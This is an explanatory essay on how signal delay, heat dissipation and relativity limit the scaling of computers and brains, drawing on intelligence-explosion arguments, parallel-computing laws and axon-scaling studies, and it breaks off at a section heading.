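# Do signal delay and relativity limit how far intelligence can scale?

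## Why the size of a computer matters to how intelligent it can be

A computer's parts take up room, signals take time to pass between them, and the machine gives off heat as it works. Most users can ignore these facts, but they matter to how intelligent a machine could become if its builders kept making it bigger. A bigger machine has more parts to compute with, but signals have farther to travel between them and can't travel faster than light.

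The question matters largely because of a short argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1959) had already described a good enough machine designing an even better one, and used the word "explosion", in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM.

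Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises. The argument depends most on the one he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis in turn assumes that computation can keep growing and that intelligence grows with it. The explosion could perhaps continue for a while without new hardware, since better software also makes better machines, and Chalmers thought software was the bigger bottleneck in AI. But Good also relied on hardware. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent, and he imagined a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". He also expected it to be "ultraparallel",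 with vast numbers of elements working at once. Electronic pulses might come a million times faster than the brain's, but he doubted that speed alone would make up for billions of neurons working together.

A machine of that kind has a great many parts, and they have to go somewhere.

### Space, time and heat

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed what known physics allows very large computers to do. Processing elements and memory cells have a smallest possible size, and each needs some minimum time to change state. A single processor can therefore be improved only so far before a builder has to add more processors alongside it. These processors take time to exchange signals, and the energy they use produces heat. Packing them closer together shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove.

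A larger computer has less surface through which to shed heat, relative to its volume. If a spherical computer doubles in width, its volume increases eightfold but its surface only fourfold. If each cubic centimetre keeps computing at the same rate, each square centimetre of surface has to carry away twice as much heat. Ordinary computers produce heat partly because they discard information as they run, as when a chip overwrites a stored number. Each discarded bit produces at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and conventional computers give off roughly a hundred million times that. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) worked out that, past a certain size, the useful computing in such a machine grows with its surface rather than its volume, so most of the interior has to sit idle or serve as memory.

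Reversible computers, which conserve information instead of discarding it, can scale better with size. Earley's upper bound for them grows as the radius to the power 2.5, so doubling the width allows up to 5.7 times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary computer. This is still less than the eightfold increase in material.

### Two effects of relativity

Relativity limits large computers in two ways that have little to do with each other in practice.

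The finite speed of light delays signals in every machine, whatever it weighs. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which is one tick of a one-gigahertz clock, and signals in wires are slower. Engineers already have to deal with this delay. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) pointed out that a clock cycle had become far too short for a signal to cross an entire chip. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) put the delay across a stadium-sized supercomputer at several hundred clock cycles.

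Gravity also affects how fast a very large computer appears to run. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, clocks near a large mass run slow compared with clocks far away. Earley describes how a computer of astronomical size would work at its normal rate inside but look slow to a distant user. If the builders pack in too much mass for the machine's radius, it collapses into a black hole. A solid ball of constant density collapses by the time its radius shrinks to nine-eighths of the Schwarzschild radius, which is the radius of a black hole of the same mass. Just before collapse, the ball would appear from far away to run at about 17 per cent of its normal speed. Earley calculates that the figure would be a third if the same mass were arranged in a thin shell.

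Gravity's relativistic effects are significant only for extremely massive or extremely dense objects. For anything less extreme than a collapsing star, the part of relativity that matters is signal delay. The Schwarzschild radius for the Earth's mass is nine millimetres. To a distant user, gravity would slow a computer with the Earth's size and mass by less than one part in a billion, or a few hundredths of a second per year. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to cross the same machine, enough time for a one-gigahertz processor to run 42 million cycles.

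A user could gain computing time by sitting deep in a gravitational field, where clocks run slower, while a computer runs far outside it. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, show that the speed-up from such schemes is also limited, and that the limit depends on the energies the user and the computer can withstand. Their formula rules out unlimited acceleration but allows very large finite speed-ups.

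### Chess by post

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of work. Suppose two people in different countries play chess by post, each letter takes two days, and each player needs an hour to choose a move. The moves of a single game are *serial work* because each depends on the one before it, so a player must wait for the opponent's letter before choosing a move. A game of 40 moves a side needs 80 letters and lasts a little over 160 days.

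The two days are the *latency*, or signal delay. They include sorting and handling as well as driving, just as the delay in a computer includes switching and software overhead as well as the signal's travel time. The *bandwidth* is the number of letters the postal vans can carry in a day. Bigger vans would not speed up this game, because there is never more than one letter in the post. Quicker thinking would speed it up very little. If both players chose their moves ten times faster, they would finish three days sooner.

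If twenty pairs of players each play a game at the same time, the games are *parallel work*, because none has to wait for another. *Throughput*, the number of moves per day across all the games, rises twentyfold, but each game still takes more than five months.

In much real computing, parts of the work can run separately for a while but then need each other's results. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) models a supercomputer as a continuous material running two standard numerical methods, the conjugate gradient method and the fast Fourier transform, which repeatedly combine results from all over the machine. It concludes that the speed of light would quickly limit these methods even on computers packed orders of magnitude more densely than today's.

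### The delay ratio

What held up the chess players was the length of the post compared with the length of a think, 48 hours against one. Sandberg gives a general formula for this comparison:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The length is the distance across the system, and the cycle time is the time one basic step takes, such as a clock tick in a chip. S, the *delay ratio*, is then the number of steps that one part could complete while a signal arrives from the far side. For the human brain Sandberg takes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle time of one millisecond:

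S = 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1

A signal crosses the brain in about the time a neuron needs for one step, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Only the fastest nerve fibres reach 100 metres per second, and slower fibres raise the ratio of crossing time to step time. But most neurons leave far more than a millisecond between spikes, which lowers it.

The same formula gives very different results for other systems. The machines in rows two to four below are simple illustrations, with a one-gigahertz clock and signals that travel at the speed of light.

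| System | Length | Signal speed | Cycle time | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 |
| Machine the size of a brain | 0.1 m | 300,000 km/s | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Machine filling a large hall | 100 m | 300,000 km/s | 1 ns | 330 |
| Machine as wide as the Earth | 12,700 km | 300,000 km/s | 1 ns | 42 million |
| Human-like mind at human speed | 30,000 km | 300,000 km/s | 0.1 s | 1 |

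The last row comes from a remark by Sandberg. A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, so a similar mind running at normal speed could stretch over some 30,000 kilometres before light-speed delays began to slow it down. In a system that works in nanoseconds, delays matter over just a few centimetres. The effect of distance therefore depends on how fast the system works, and speeding up the parts makes the ratio S worse. Halving the cycle time doubles S unless the machine shrinks or its signals travel faster. Once the signals move at the speed of light, only shrinking the machine can help.

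Whether a high ratio is a drawback depends on the work. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses nearly the same quantity, the time to send a message across a computer divided by the time per operation, to measure how parallel the computer is. A large machine with its energy spread evenly through it suits work that splits up easily or needs a lot of memory, while a compact one suits highly serial work. A builder could therefore use an S of 42 million to judge which jobs the machine would do well, but its implications for intelligence depend on how much of thinking is serial, which physics does not establish.

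### Three questions about a ceiling

Arguments about the limits of machine intelligence tend to run three questions together.

The easiest question is whether intelligence has a ceiling at all. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, rule out endless growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies equations in which capability becomes infinite within a finite time, but he is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. There may well be several ceilings at different heights. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would find some events too chaotic to predict, that the best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and that an explosion could stall before reaching either limit because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

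Most of the disagreement is about how far away the ceiling is. According to *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), there is no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is close to the limit or that the limit is far beyond it. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human processing is even close to what is physically possible. A ceiling ten per cent above the human level would make for a very different future from one a million times above it. Good's argument requires only that the ceiling be high enough for machines to far surpass people. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, notes that Good never argued for improvement without limit.

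The limit might apply to a single unified mind, whose parts have to exchange results often enough to act as one, or to the total thinking done by any number of minds, however much they communicate. Postal delay determines how long one game of correspondence chess takes, but not how many games a country can play in a year. Similarly, a proof that one mind cannot usefully grow beyond a certain size would not establish how much a large population of smaller minds could do. Conversely, a vast total of operations per second does not show that any one mind can use them all.

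### Measuring intelligence

Answering any of this with numbers would require a scale of intelligence, and no agreed scale extends beyond the human range. Loosemore, who argues that an intelligence explosion is likely, acknowledges this and relies on the everyday notion of intelligence. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they might not agree on what numbers to attach to the ranks. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware can therefore be true on one reasonable scale and false on another.

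In practice, people use stand-ins for intelligence, mainly speed, throughput and performance on tests. Speed is how quickly a system completes a chain of serial steps. Chalmers treats it as distinct from intelligence, whereas Loosemore counts faster thought as a form of greater intelligence, arguing that human-level thinking would achieve more if it ran a thousand times faster. Throughput, the number of operations a system performs per second, is the easiest of the three to calculate from physics, but it doesn't measure whether those operations achieve anything. Test scores come closest to what most people mean by intelligence, but they have ceilings. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, more intelligence can't raise its score.

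## Chips and machines built from many processors

A processor running at 4 gigahertz starts a new clock cycle every quarter of a nanosecond. Light travels 7.5 centimetres in that time, about three times the width of a large chip, so the speed of light alone would hardly constrain chip design. But signals in a chip's wires travel more slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on the physics of very large computers, assumes they move at a tenth of light speed. At that speed, a signal covers 7.5 millimetres per cycle and needs three or four cycles to cross a chip 2.5 centimetres wide.

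### Wires, heat and the move to many cores

Wires became the bottleneck because shrinking makes transistors switch faster but doesn't speed up wires. To send a bit, a transistor has to charge a wire to a new voltage, and the time this takes grows with the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, which is the charge it absorbs per volt. If engineers halve the width, height and spacing of a wire that still has to cross the whole chip, its cross-section falls to a quarter, so its resistance rises fourfold. Its capacitance stays about the same, so the signal takes about four times as long.

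In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Igor Markov writes that until about 2000 most of the delay in a chip came from its gates, the small groups of transistors that do the logic. Since then, wires have become slower relative to gates with each generation. Thicker wires are faster but take up more room, so designers use thick wires for long connections and thin ones for short connections. By 2014 chips had as many as 16 layers of wiring, with the wires in some layers spaced 32 times as widely as in others. Designers also break up long wires with repeaters, which are gates that boost the signal and pass it on. Repeaters use power and space but do no computation, and according to Markov they made up 50 to 80 per cent of all the gates in high-performance chips.

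Clock speeds stalled a few years later, mainly because of heat. The power a circuit uses while switching is proportional to its clock frequency and to the square of its supply voltage. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat per square centimetre roughly constant even as the clock sped up. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower the voltage fast enough. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling. Industry forecasters had expected 10 gigahertz from a generation of chips that ran at 3 or 4.

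Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Suppose one core is replaced by two that each run at half the frequency, and the slower clock allows the voltage to drop by a fifth. Together, the two can do as many operations per second as the original using about 64 per cent of the power, but only if the program divides into two parts that can run at the same time.

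In earlier machines, too, packing parts closely to shorten the wires made cooling harder. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, had a clock period of 12.5 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3.75 metres. Its designers arranged the cabinet as an arc of wedge-shaped columns to keep the wires inside short. The Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer* gives the longest wire as three feet, while *CRAY 1*, an online description of the machine, gives four. Light would take between a quarter and a third of the clock period to travel that length, and the circuits had to do their work in the remaining time. The dense packing created what *The CRAY-1 Computer System* calls a "mammoth cooling problem". Copper plates between the circuit boards carried the heat to tubes of flowing Freon, and the machine drew 115 kilowatts.

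### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a fraction s of the running time is serial work and the builder uses N processors, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

A program that needs 100 hours on one processor might spend 5 of them on serial work, which can't be divided among processors. With 100 processors, the other 95 hours of work take 57 minutes, so the whole job takes just under 6 hours, a speed-up of about 17. With 1,000 processors, it takes 5 hours and 6 minutes. The serial work still takes 5 hours however many processors are added, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

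How much this matters depends on s, which can be tiny. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis* gives the example of a two-second program whose only serial part is a two-nanosecond button click. Amdahl's law then allows a billionfold speed-up.

People with bigger computers also tend to give them bigger problems. If the serial part stays at 5 hours while each of 1,000 processors does 95 hours of parallel work, the machine does about 950 times as much work in 100 hours as one processor would. John Gustafson made this point in 1988, and it is now called Gustafson's law. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), the gain continues as the machine grows if each processor exchanges data only with its immediate neighbours, because the ratio of communication to computation then stays constant. Even so, doing a thousand times as much work often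 increases the size of the problem that can be solved by a smaller factor. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows and columns takes about n³ steps by the standard method, so a thousandfold increase in work allows tables only ten times as wide.

Neither law accounts for the time signals take to travel. If none of the work is serial, Amdahl's formula lets the speed-up grow without limit as N increases. The geometry of space makes this impossible whenever all the work has to contribute to a single answer.

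### The limit that geometry sets

Suppose a question enters a machine at one point and the answer leaves from the same point a time T later. An operation can use the question and affect the answer only if a signal has time to reach it and another has time to get back. If it happens at distance r from that point, at time t after the question arrives, then

r ≤ ct and r ≤ c(T − t)

where c is the speed of light. At any moment, therefore, all the useful operations lie within a ball. Its radius grows at the speed of light for the first half of the time, reaches cT/2, and then shrinks back to nothing.

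During the first half the ball's volume at time t is (4/3)π(ct)³. Adding up the volume over that half gives

∫ (4/3)πc³t³ dt, from 0 to T/2, = (π/3)c³(T/2)⁴ = (π/48)c³T⁴

The second half contributes the same amount, so the total is (π/24)c³T⁴. This is a quantity of space multiplied by time, and a cubic metre of machinery running for one second uses up one unit of it. If each cubic metre can perform at most ρ operations per second, the number of operations W that can go into the answer satisfies

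W ≤ (π/24)ρc³T⁴

Once a machine has reached the limit, sixteen times as much connected work therefore takes at least twice as long, however many processors its builder adds. Better components that pack sixteen times as much computing into each cubic metre only halve the minimum time.

The bound changes little if the machine already holds most of the data it needs. Operations can then start before the question arrives, but they must still be close enough to affect the answer. The available region of spacetime becomes eight times as large, (π/3)c³T⁴, and the shortest possible time for a given amount of work falls by about 40 per cent. The work still grows as T⁴. The bound also doesn't limit how much work can go into one answer, because a larger machine can always do more if its user is willing to wait.

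A formula from Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, leads to the same fourth root from a different direction. They express the running time of a job as the sum of the time for computing, the time for fetching data from outside and the time for signals to cross the part of the machine in use. Leaving out the fetching, a job that needs one exchange across a volume V takes roughly

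W/(ρV) + V^(1/3)/c

A larger machine spends less time computing but more time waiting for signals. For an amount of work W, the best volume is proportional to W^(3/4) and the shortest time to W^(1/4), so sixteen times the work needs a machine eight times as large and takes twice as long. Beyond the best size, extra hardware slows the job, and Karp and colleagues note that using only a fraction of the machine can be better.

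Heat tightens the limit for a machine that runs continuously. Suppose each square metre of its surface can carry away q watts and each operation gives off e joules. The largest ball that the signals allow has a radius of cT/2 and a surface area of πc²T². In a time T it can shed πqc²T³ joules, so

W ≤ πqc²T³/e

Now eight times as much work takes at least twice as long. A machine built for a single burst could let its material absorb the heat, but the volume of material also grows only as T³. Reversible computers would do somewhat better. Earley's upper bound on their speed grows as the radius to the power 2.5, which corresponds to work growing as T^3.5.

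### How far today's machines are from the limit

We assume that each cubic metre of an AI rack in 2026 performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and uses about 100 kilowatts. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, here at the low precision that AI models use.) We also assume that the machine's outer surface can remove 100 watts of heat per square centimetre. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts ordinary processors somewhat below that figure.

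| Time T | Greatest width of the region | Limit from signals (T⁴) | Limit from heat (T³) | One cubic metre of racks in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 300 m | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹² FLOP |
| 1 millisecond | 300 km | 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP |

If a machine must answer within a microsecond, signal delay limits it to 3.5 million times the computation that one cubic metre of racks can do in that time. Reaching that limit would take a solid ball of racks 300 metres wide, drawing about 1.4 terawatts, more than a third of the world's average electricity generation. For an answer within a millisecond, the ball would be 300 kilometres wide, and heat would set a limit about a thousand times lower than signal delay does.

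At these timescales the bound is far too loose to constrain any machine people might build soon. Delay limits real machines well before they reach the bound, because their messages also pass through switches and software. This added delay matters a great deal in AI training clusters. Milani's *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines* also finds that modern computers are far from the fundamental limits on the density and speed of information, but adds that slow communication between their parts has effects similar to those of the limits.

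The margin for delay is much smaller on a single chip. If signals travel at a tenth of light speed, a circuit can send a request and get a reply within one cycle of a 4-gigahertz clock only if the other circuit is within 3.75 millimetres, which is much less than the width of a large chip.

### From a bound to a theorem

The mathematician David Fisher published a general result of this kind in 1988. Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, considered a machine that fills a space of d dimensions and sends signals at a finite speed. For a problem with I inputs, K outputs and W computations, he proved that the time is at least of the order of the largest of these three quantities:

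I^(1/d), K^(1/d), W^(1/(d+1))

The inputs and outputs appear because they also take up space. The last term is a fourth root in three dimensions, as follows from the geometry above, and a cube root on a flat chip.

A trillion computations would need at least on the order of 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Markov used this comparison to judge three-dimensional circuits, and called the gain "significant but not dramatic". With a stack of only two or three layers, the minimum number of steps still grows as the cube root of the number of computations. Improving on that requires the number of layers to grow with the problem.

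Markov also considered Fisher's bound reasonably tight, unlike most of the physical limits he reviewed. This is easier to reconcile with the enormous margins in the table because he was writing mainly about chips, where the wires are slow and the parts tightly packed. He was also concerned with how running time grows with the size of the problem, and a bound can be informative about that growth even when its constants are far from values found in practice.

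Matrix multiplication shows that the fourth root is attainable, at least in theory. Stout (2024), in *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, designed an algorithm for a three-dimensional mesh, a block of processors each wired only to its six neighbours. For n × n matrices, the algorithm performs the n³ operations of the standard method, which Fisher had used as his example, in time proportional to n^(3/4), the fourth root of n³. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, this means 1,000 steps on a billion processors. With a hundred million processors, one for each entry in a matrix, the same method needs 10,000 steps. Using more than a billion would not make it faster, because the data would have to travel too far.

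When the matrices hold ordinary numbers, which can be subtracted, Stout could use known shortcuts that need fewer than n³ multiplications. The time then falls to n^(2/3), or about 460 steps in the example. No algorithm can improve on this growth rate, because it is set by the time a signal takes to cross the smallest block that can hold the matrices. In abstract models of parallel computing, where any processor can reach any memory cell in one step, the time is around log n, or about 13 steps. The constants in Stout's algorithms are impractically large, so nobody is likely to build this machine. He notes that none of the tricks help on a flat chip, where the time always grows at least in proportion to n.

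### Which networks can keep growing

The wiring between processors matters as well as the distance, and the most convenient networks are the hardest to enlarge.

In *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, Vitanyi (1987) considered the tightest possible packing, in which N processors of unit volume fill a ball of radius (3N/4π)^(1/3). With 2ⁿ processors, the radius grows as 2^(n/3), and because signals travel at a limited speed, the computing time must grow exponentially too. This ruled out a hope, current at the time, that a machine with 2ⁿ processors could try every solution to a hard puzzle in a number of steps proportional to n.

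Vitanyi's main result concerned the length of the wires. Many parallel computers of the 1980s used a network called a hypercube, in which each processor has a name made of n binary digits and connects directly to every processor whose name differs in exactly one digit. The Connection Machine, with 65,536 very simple processors, linked its 4,096 chips this way with 24,576 wires. In a hypercube of a billion processors, any message can reach its destination in at most 30 hops. But Vitanyi proved that the average wire must get longer as the machine grows. If R is the radius of the ball of tightly packed processors, the average wire is at least 7R/(16n) long. That minimum is about nine times the width of a processor for a billion processors, and about seventy times for a trillion.

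The proof assumes that wires have no thickness and can pass through anything, so using optical fibres or laser beams would not avoid the problem. Real wires make the problem worse because they take up space, which pushes the processors apart and requires even longer wires. For wires of a fixed thickness, Vitanyi estimated that the volume of a hypercube with N processors grows as N^(3/2). Ignoring constant factors, a billion processors would then occupy about 30,000 times their own volume, and nearly all of that space would be wire. Theorists still use models that account for the space wires take up. *Energy-Time Optimal Decoding Using Expander-Graph LDPC Codes and Mesh Network Architecture* (2026) divides a three-dimensional circuit into unit cubes, each of which either computes or carries a wire, and its main design is a mesh.

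A mesh avoids the problem because its wires stay the same length however large it grows. Vitanyi suggested that meshes might ultimately be the best design for extremely large machines. Bilardi and Preparata (1993), in *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, reached a stronger conclusion. They found that if devices were as small and signals as fast as possible, only machines that connect neighbouring modules, as a square mesh does, could keep growing without losing efficiency. They also argued that such machines could not ultimately hide their delays by giving processors other work while they wait.

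In a mesh, a message to the far side has to pass through every processor on the way. A billion processors arranged in a cube measure 1,000 on each side, so the longest trip takes about 3,000 short hops, compared with 30 long ones in a hypercube. A mesh therefore suits work in which most exchanges are local. None of these theorems shows whether a large mind could work that way.

### A single processor has to wait too

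Distance is a problem for a single fast processor too, because its memory takes up room, so spreading work over many processors is not necessarily a poor substitute. As early as 1945, John von Neumann identified memory as the main bottleneck of a very fast computer.

*On Approximating the Ideal Random Access Machine by Physical Machines* (Bilardi, Ekanadham and Pattnaik, 2007) explains that if each bit needs some minimum volume, then in three dimensions the distance to the farthest of M bits grows as M^(1/3). The farthest bits in a memory a thousand times larger are therefore ten times as far away. In the usual theory of algorithms, every memory access counts as a single step, whatever the size of the memory.

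When signal delay limits speed, 1,000 processors can be more than 1,000 times as fast as one. Suppose they split a large memory, so that each has a thousandth of it close by. The farthest bit in each share is then a tenth as far away as it was for a single processor. If each processor mostly needs its own data and spends most of its time waiting for memory, it works about ten times as fast as the single processor did, and all 1,000 together work about 10,000 times as fast.

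Bilardi and Preparata (1995) showed in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* that such gains, greater than the number of processors, are possible for machines laid out in a line or on a flat grid. In a companion paper, *Lower bounds to processor-time tradeoffs under bounded-speed message propagation* (1995), they proved that no better program for the smaller machine could remove the advantage.

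Markov gives the standard argument that N processors should never be more than N times as fast as one, since one processor can imitate N of them by taking turns. When they are slightly more than N times as fast in practice, it is because they bring extra cache (small, fast memory next to the processor), and a buyer could get the same benefit from one processor with a larger cache. This works as long as the larger cache can be just as fast. At the physical limits it can't be, because the memory in a larger cache is farther from the processor on average.

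A single processor can recover some of the loss by sending out new memory requests before the earlier ones have come back. Bilardi and colleagues designed a memory that accepts a request on every cycle, and a processor that can keep track of all the outstanding ones. Many standard programs, including matrix multiplication and the sorting method quicksort, could then run in a time proportional to their number of instructions, despite the distance to memory. The method stops working when the processor needs the result of one request to know where to send the next. Merging two sorted lists partly has this problem, because each comparison determines which item to fetch next. Bilardi and colleagues shortened the waits by moving batches of likely items closer in advance, but left open whether merging could run at full speed. If each request depends on the previous one and the items are scattered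 at random, there is no way to know which items to move, and each step takes longer as the memory grows.

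## Brains and the cost of making them larger

A neuron sends its output along an axon, a thin fibre that may end a fraction of a millimetre away or on the far side of the brain. The signal is a brief pulse of voltage. Ion channels, tiny pores in the axon's membrane, open when the voltage rises and let charged atoms in. This raises the voltage a little farther along and opens the channels there. The axon therefore rebuilds the pulse at every point, which keeps it at full strength but takes time. Many axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps, and rebuild the pulse only at the gaps, so their signals travel faster.

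Thicker axons also carry signals faster. Speed rises roughly with the square root of the diameter in a bare axon, and in direct proportion to it in a myelinated one. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, use about 1 metre per second for a bare axon one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide and 5 metres per second for a myelinated one. Axons in mouse cortex average 0.3 micrometres wide, according to Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, so without myelin they would carry signals at about half a metre per second. The thickest axons in mammals' brains and spinal cords are about 20 micrometres wide, so with myelin they would carry signals at about 100 metres per second.

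The table gives the time a signal would need to cross each of three brains at these speeds. The times are rough because each brain's width is estimated as the cube root of its volume.

| Brain | Width | Bare axon, 0.3 µm wide | Myelinated axon, 1 µm wide | Myelinated axon, 20 µm wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.8 cm | 14 ms | 1.6 ms | 0.08 ms |
| Human | 11 cm | 200 ms | 22 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Elephant | 17 cm | 300 ms | 33 ms | 1.7 ms |

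An elephant's brain has about 9,000 times the volume of a mouse's but is only 21 times as wide, so the delay along any one kind of axon grows much more slowly than brain volume. Few long axons in a human brain are close to 20 micrometres wide. A typical one has a delay ratio of about 20, whereas Sandberg got a ratio of 1 using the fastest fibres.

### Why fast wiring runs out of room

A larger brain could in principle avoid longer delays by growing thicker axons. Suppose a brain's width L increases and the time to cross it has to stay the same. Signals must then travel faster in proportion to L. In a myelinated axon this means that the diameter D must also grow in proportion to L. The axon's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its diameter:

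L × D² ∝ L × L² = L³

The volume of the brain also grows as L³, so each of these axons takes up the same fraction of the brain as before, and the larger brain has room for no more of them than the smaller one. If the brain doubles in width and its neurons stay the same size, eight times as many neurons share the same number of fast connections.

Bare axons are worse. Their speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so D must grow as L², and the volume of each axon becomes

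L × D² ∝ L × L⁴ = L⁵

If a brain doubles in width, an unmyelinated axon that crosses it needs 32 times the volume to keep the signal delay the same. The brain itself has only eight times the volume, so only a quarter as many of these axons fit in the same share of the brain.

Wen and Chklovskii approached the problem from the other side, by fixing the number of connections and working out the delay. In their model each of N neurons sends one long myelinated axon to another part of the brain. If these axons make up most of the brain's volume, then L³ ≈ N × L × D², which simplifies to L ≈ √N × D. A signal travels at a speed of B × D, where B is a constant, so the delay is

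T ≈ L / (B × D) ≈ √N / B

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also push the parts of the brain farther apart. The two effects cancel, so the delay doesn't depend on axon diameter. Similarly, the wires in Vitanyi's hypercubes took up so much space that they had to be longer.

A signal that travels at 5 metres per second for each micrometre of axon width covers five million axon diameters every second. The formula then gives a delay of 0.6 milliseconds for the ten million neurons of a mouse's neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and 20 milliseconds for the roughly ten billion in a human's. These are estimates to within a factor of ten, and they are lower bounds because the model leaves out the space that everything else takes up. The formula also implies that at most about (B × T)² long axons can deliver a signal within a time T. For one millisecond, the limit is 25 million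 axons, however large the brain is.

Signals would take far longer to travel between neurons if every neuron were connected to every other. A network of n neurons would need about n² synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and these take up space. With bare axons of the best possible width, the delay grows as n^(2/3). Wen and Chklovskii calculate that a delay of about a millisecond allows a network of roughly 10,000 neurons. This is about the size of a cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex whose neurons connect densely with one another. A fully connected human neocortex would have delays of several seconds.

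Brains have many short connections and few long ones. According to Laughlin and Sejnowski, two neurons in the same column of cortex, a millimetre across, have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly connected, while two distant cortical neurons have about a one in a million chance. The long axons, many of them insulated with myelin, mostly run through the white matter, while the grey matter contains the cell bodies, synapses and short connections. Wen and Chklovskii attribute this separation to signal delay. They argue that running thick axons through the grey matter would push its neurons apart and lengthen the short connections between them. Thickening those connections, which lack myelin, could not fully make up for the added delay.

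### How real brains deal with the problem

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared the volumes of grey and white matter in 59 mammal species whose brains differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000. White matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter comes with about 17 times as much white matter. They explain the exponent by assuming that the number of long axons is proportional to the volume of grey matter and that the axons' average thickness stays constant. Axon length grows as the cube root of that volume, which gives an exponent of 4/3, and a correction for the slightly thicker cortex of larger brains lowers it to 1.23.

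If all the axons in white matter had thickened enough to keep delays constant as brains grew, each axon's volume would have grown roughly in proportion to the grey matter. White matter would then have grown as the square of grey matter, increasing a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in grey matter. Mammals with large brains evidently have longer delays on most of their connections.

The exponent may not apply to all mammals. Mota and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, compared several groups of mammals and concluded that white matter does not follow a universal scaling law. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that the volume of the cortex, including its white matter, grows as the number of its neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons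 therefore need about 45 times the volume in a rodent and about nine times in a primate.

Wiring takes up a larger share of bigger primate brains, but primates limit the increase partly by connecting less. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a 2021 comparison of 14 primate species from the galago to humans, found that white matter rises from about a third of the cerebrum to 48 per cent as brains get larger. Even so, distant regions become less well connected.

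Larger brains have some thicker axons. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) examined white matter from animals ranging from shrews to whales and found a shift in larger brains from thin, slow, unmyelinated axons towards thick, fast, myelinated ones. In every species, the fastest axons could carry a signal across the neocortex in one to five milliseconds, but these axons are a minority. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, have similar widths across species, and only a few are much thicker in larger brains.

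The longest human connections seem to have some of this extra width. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, published in August 2025, found that long-range fibres are thicker and have more myelin than those linking neighbouring areas. Speed may not be the only reason, since a thick axon can also support more branches and synapses at its far end and transmit information at a higher rate.

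In December 2025, *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reported that signals take about as long to cross between the two halves of the brain in rats as in monkeys and humans, although the distance is much shorter in rats. The microscopy study *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* points out that electrical recordings tend to pick up the fastest axons and miss the slow ones, so larger brains may cancel out the added delay only in their minority of thick axons, while signals in typical axons take longer to cross. The microscopy study also suggests that long delays may be useful to the brain.

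### Delay and the two halves of the brain

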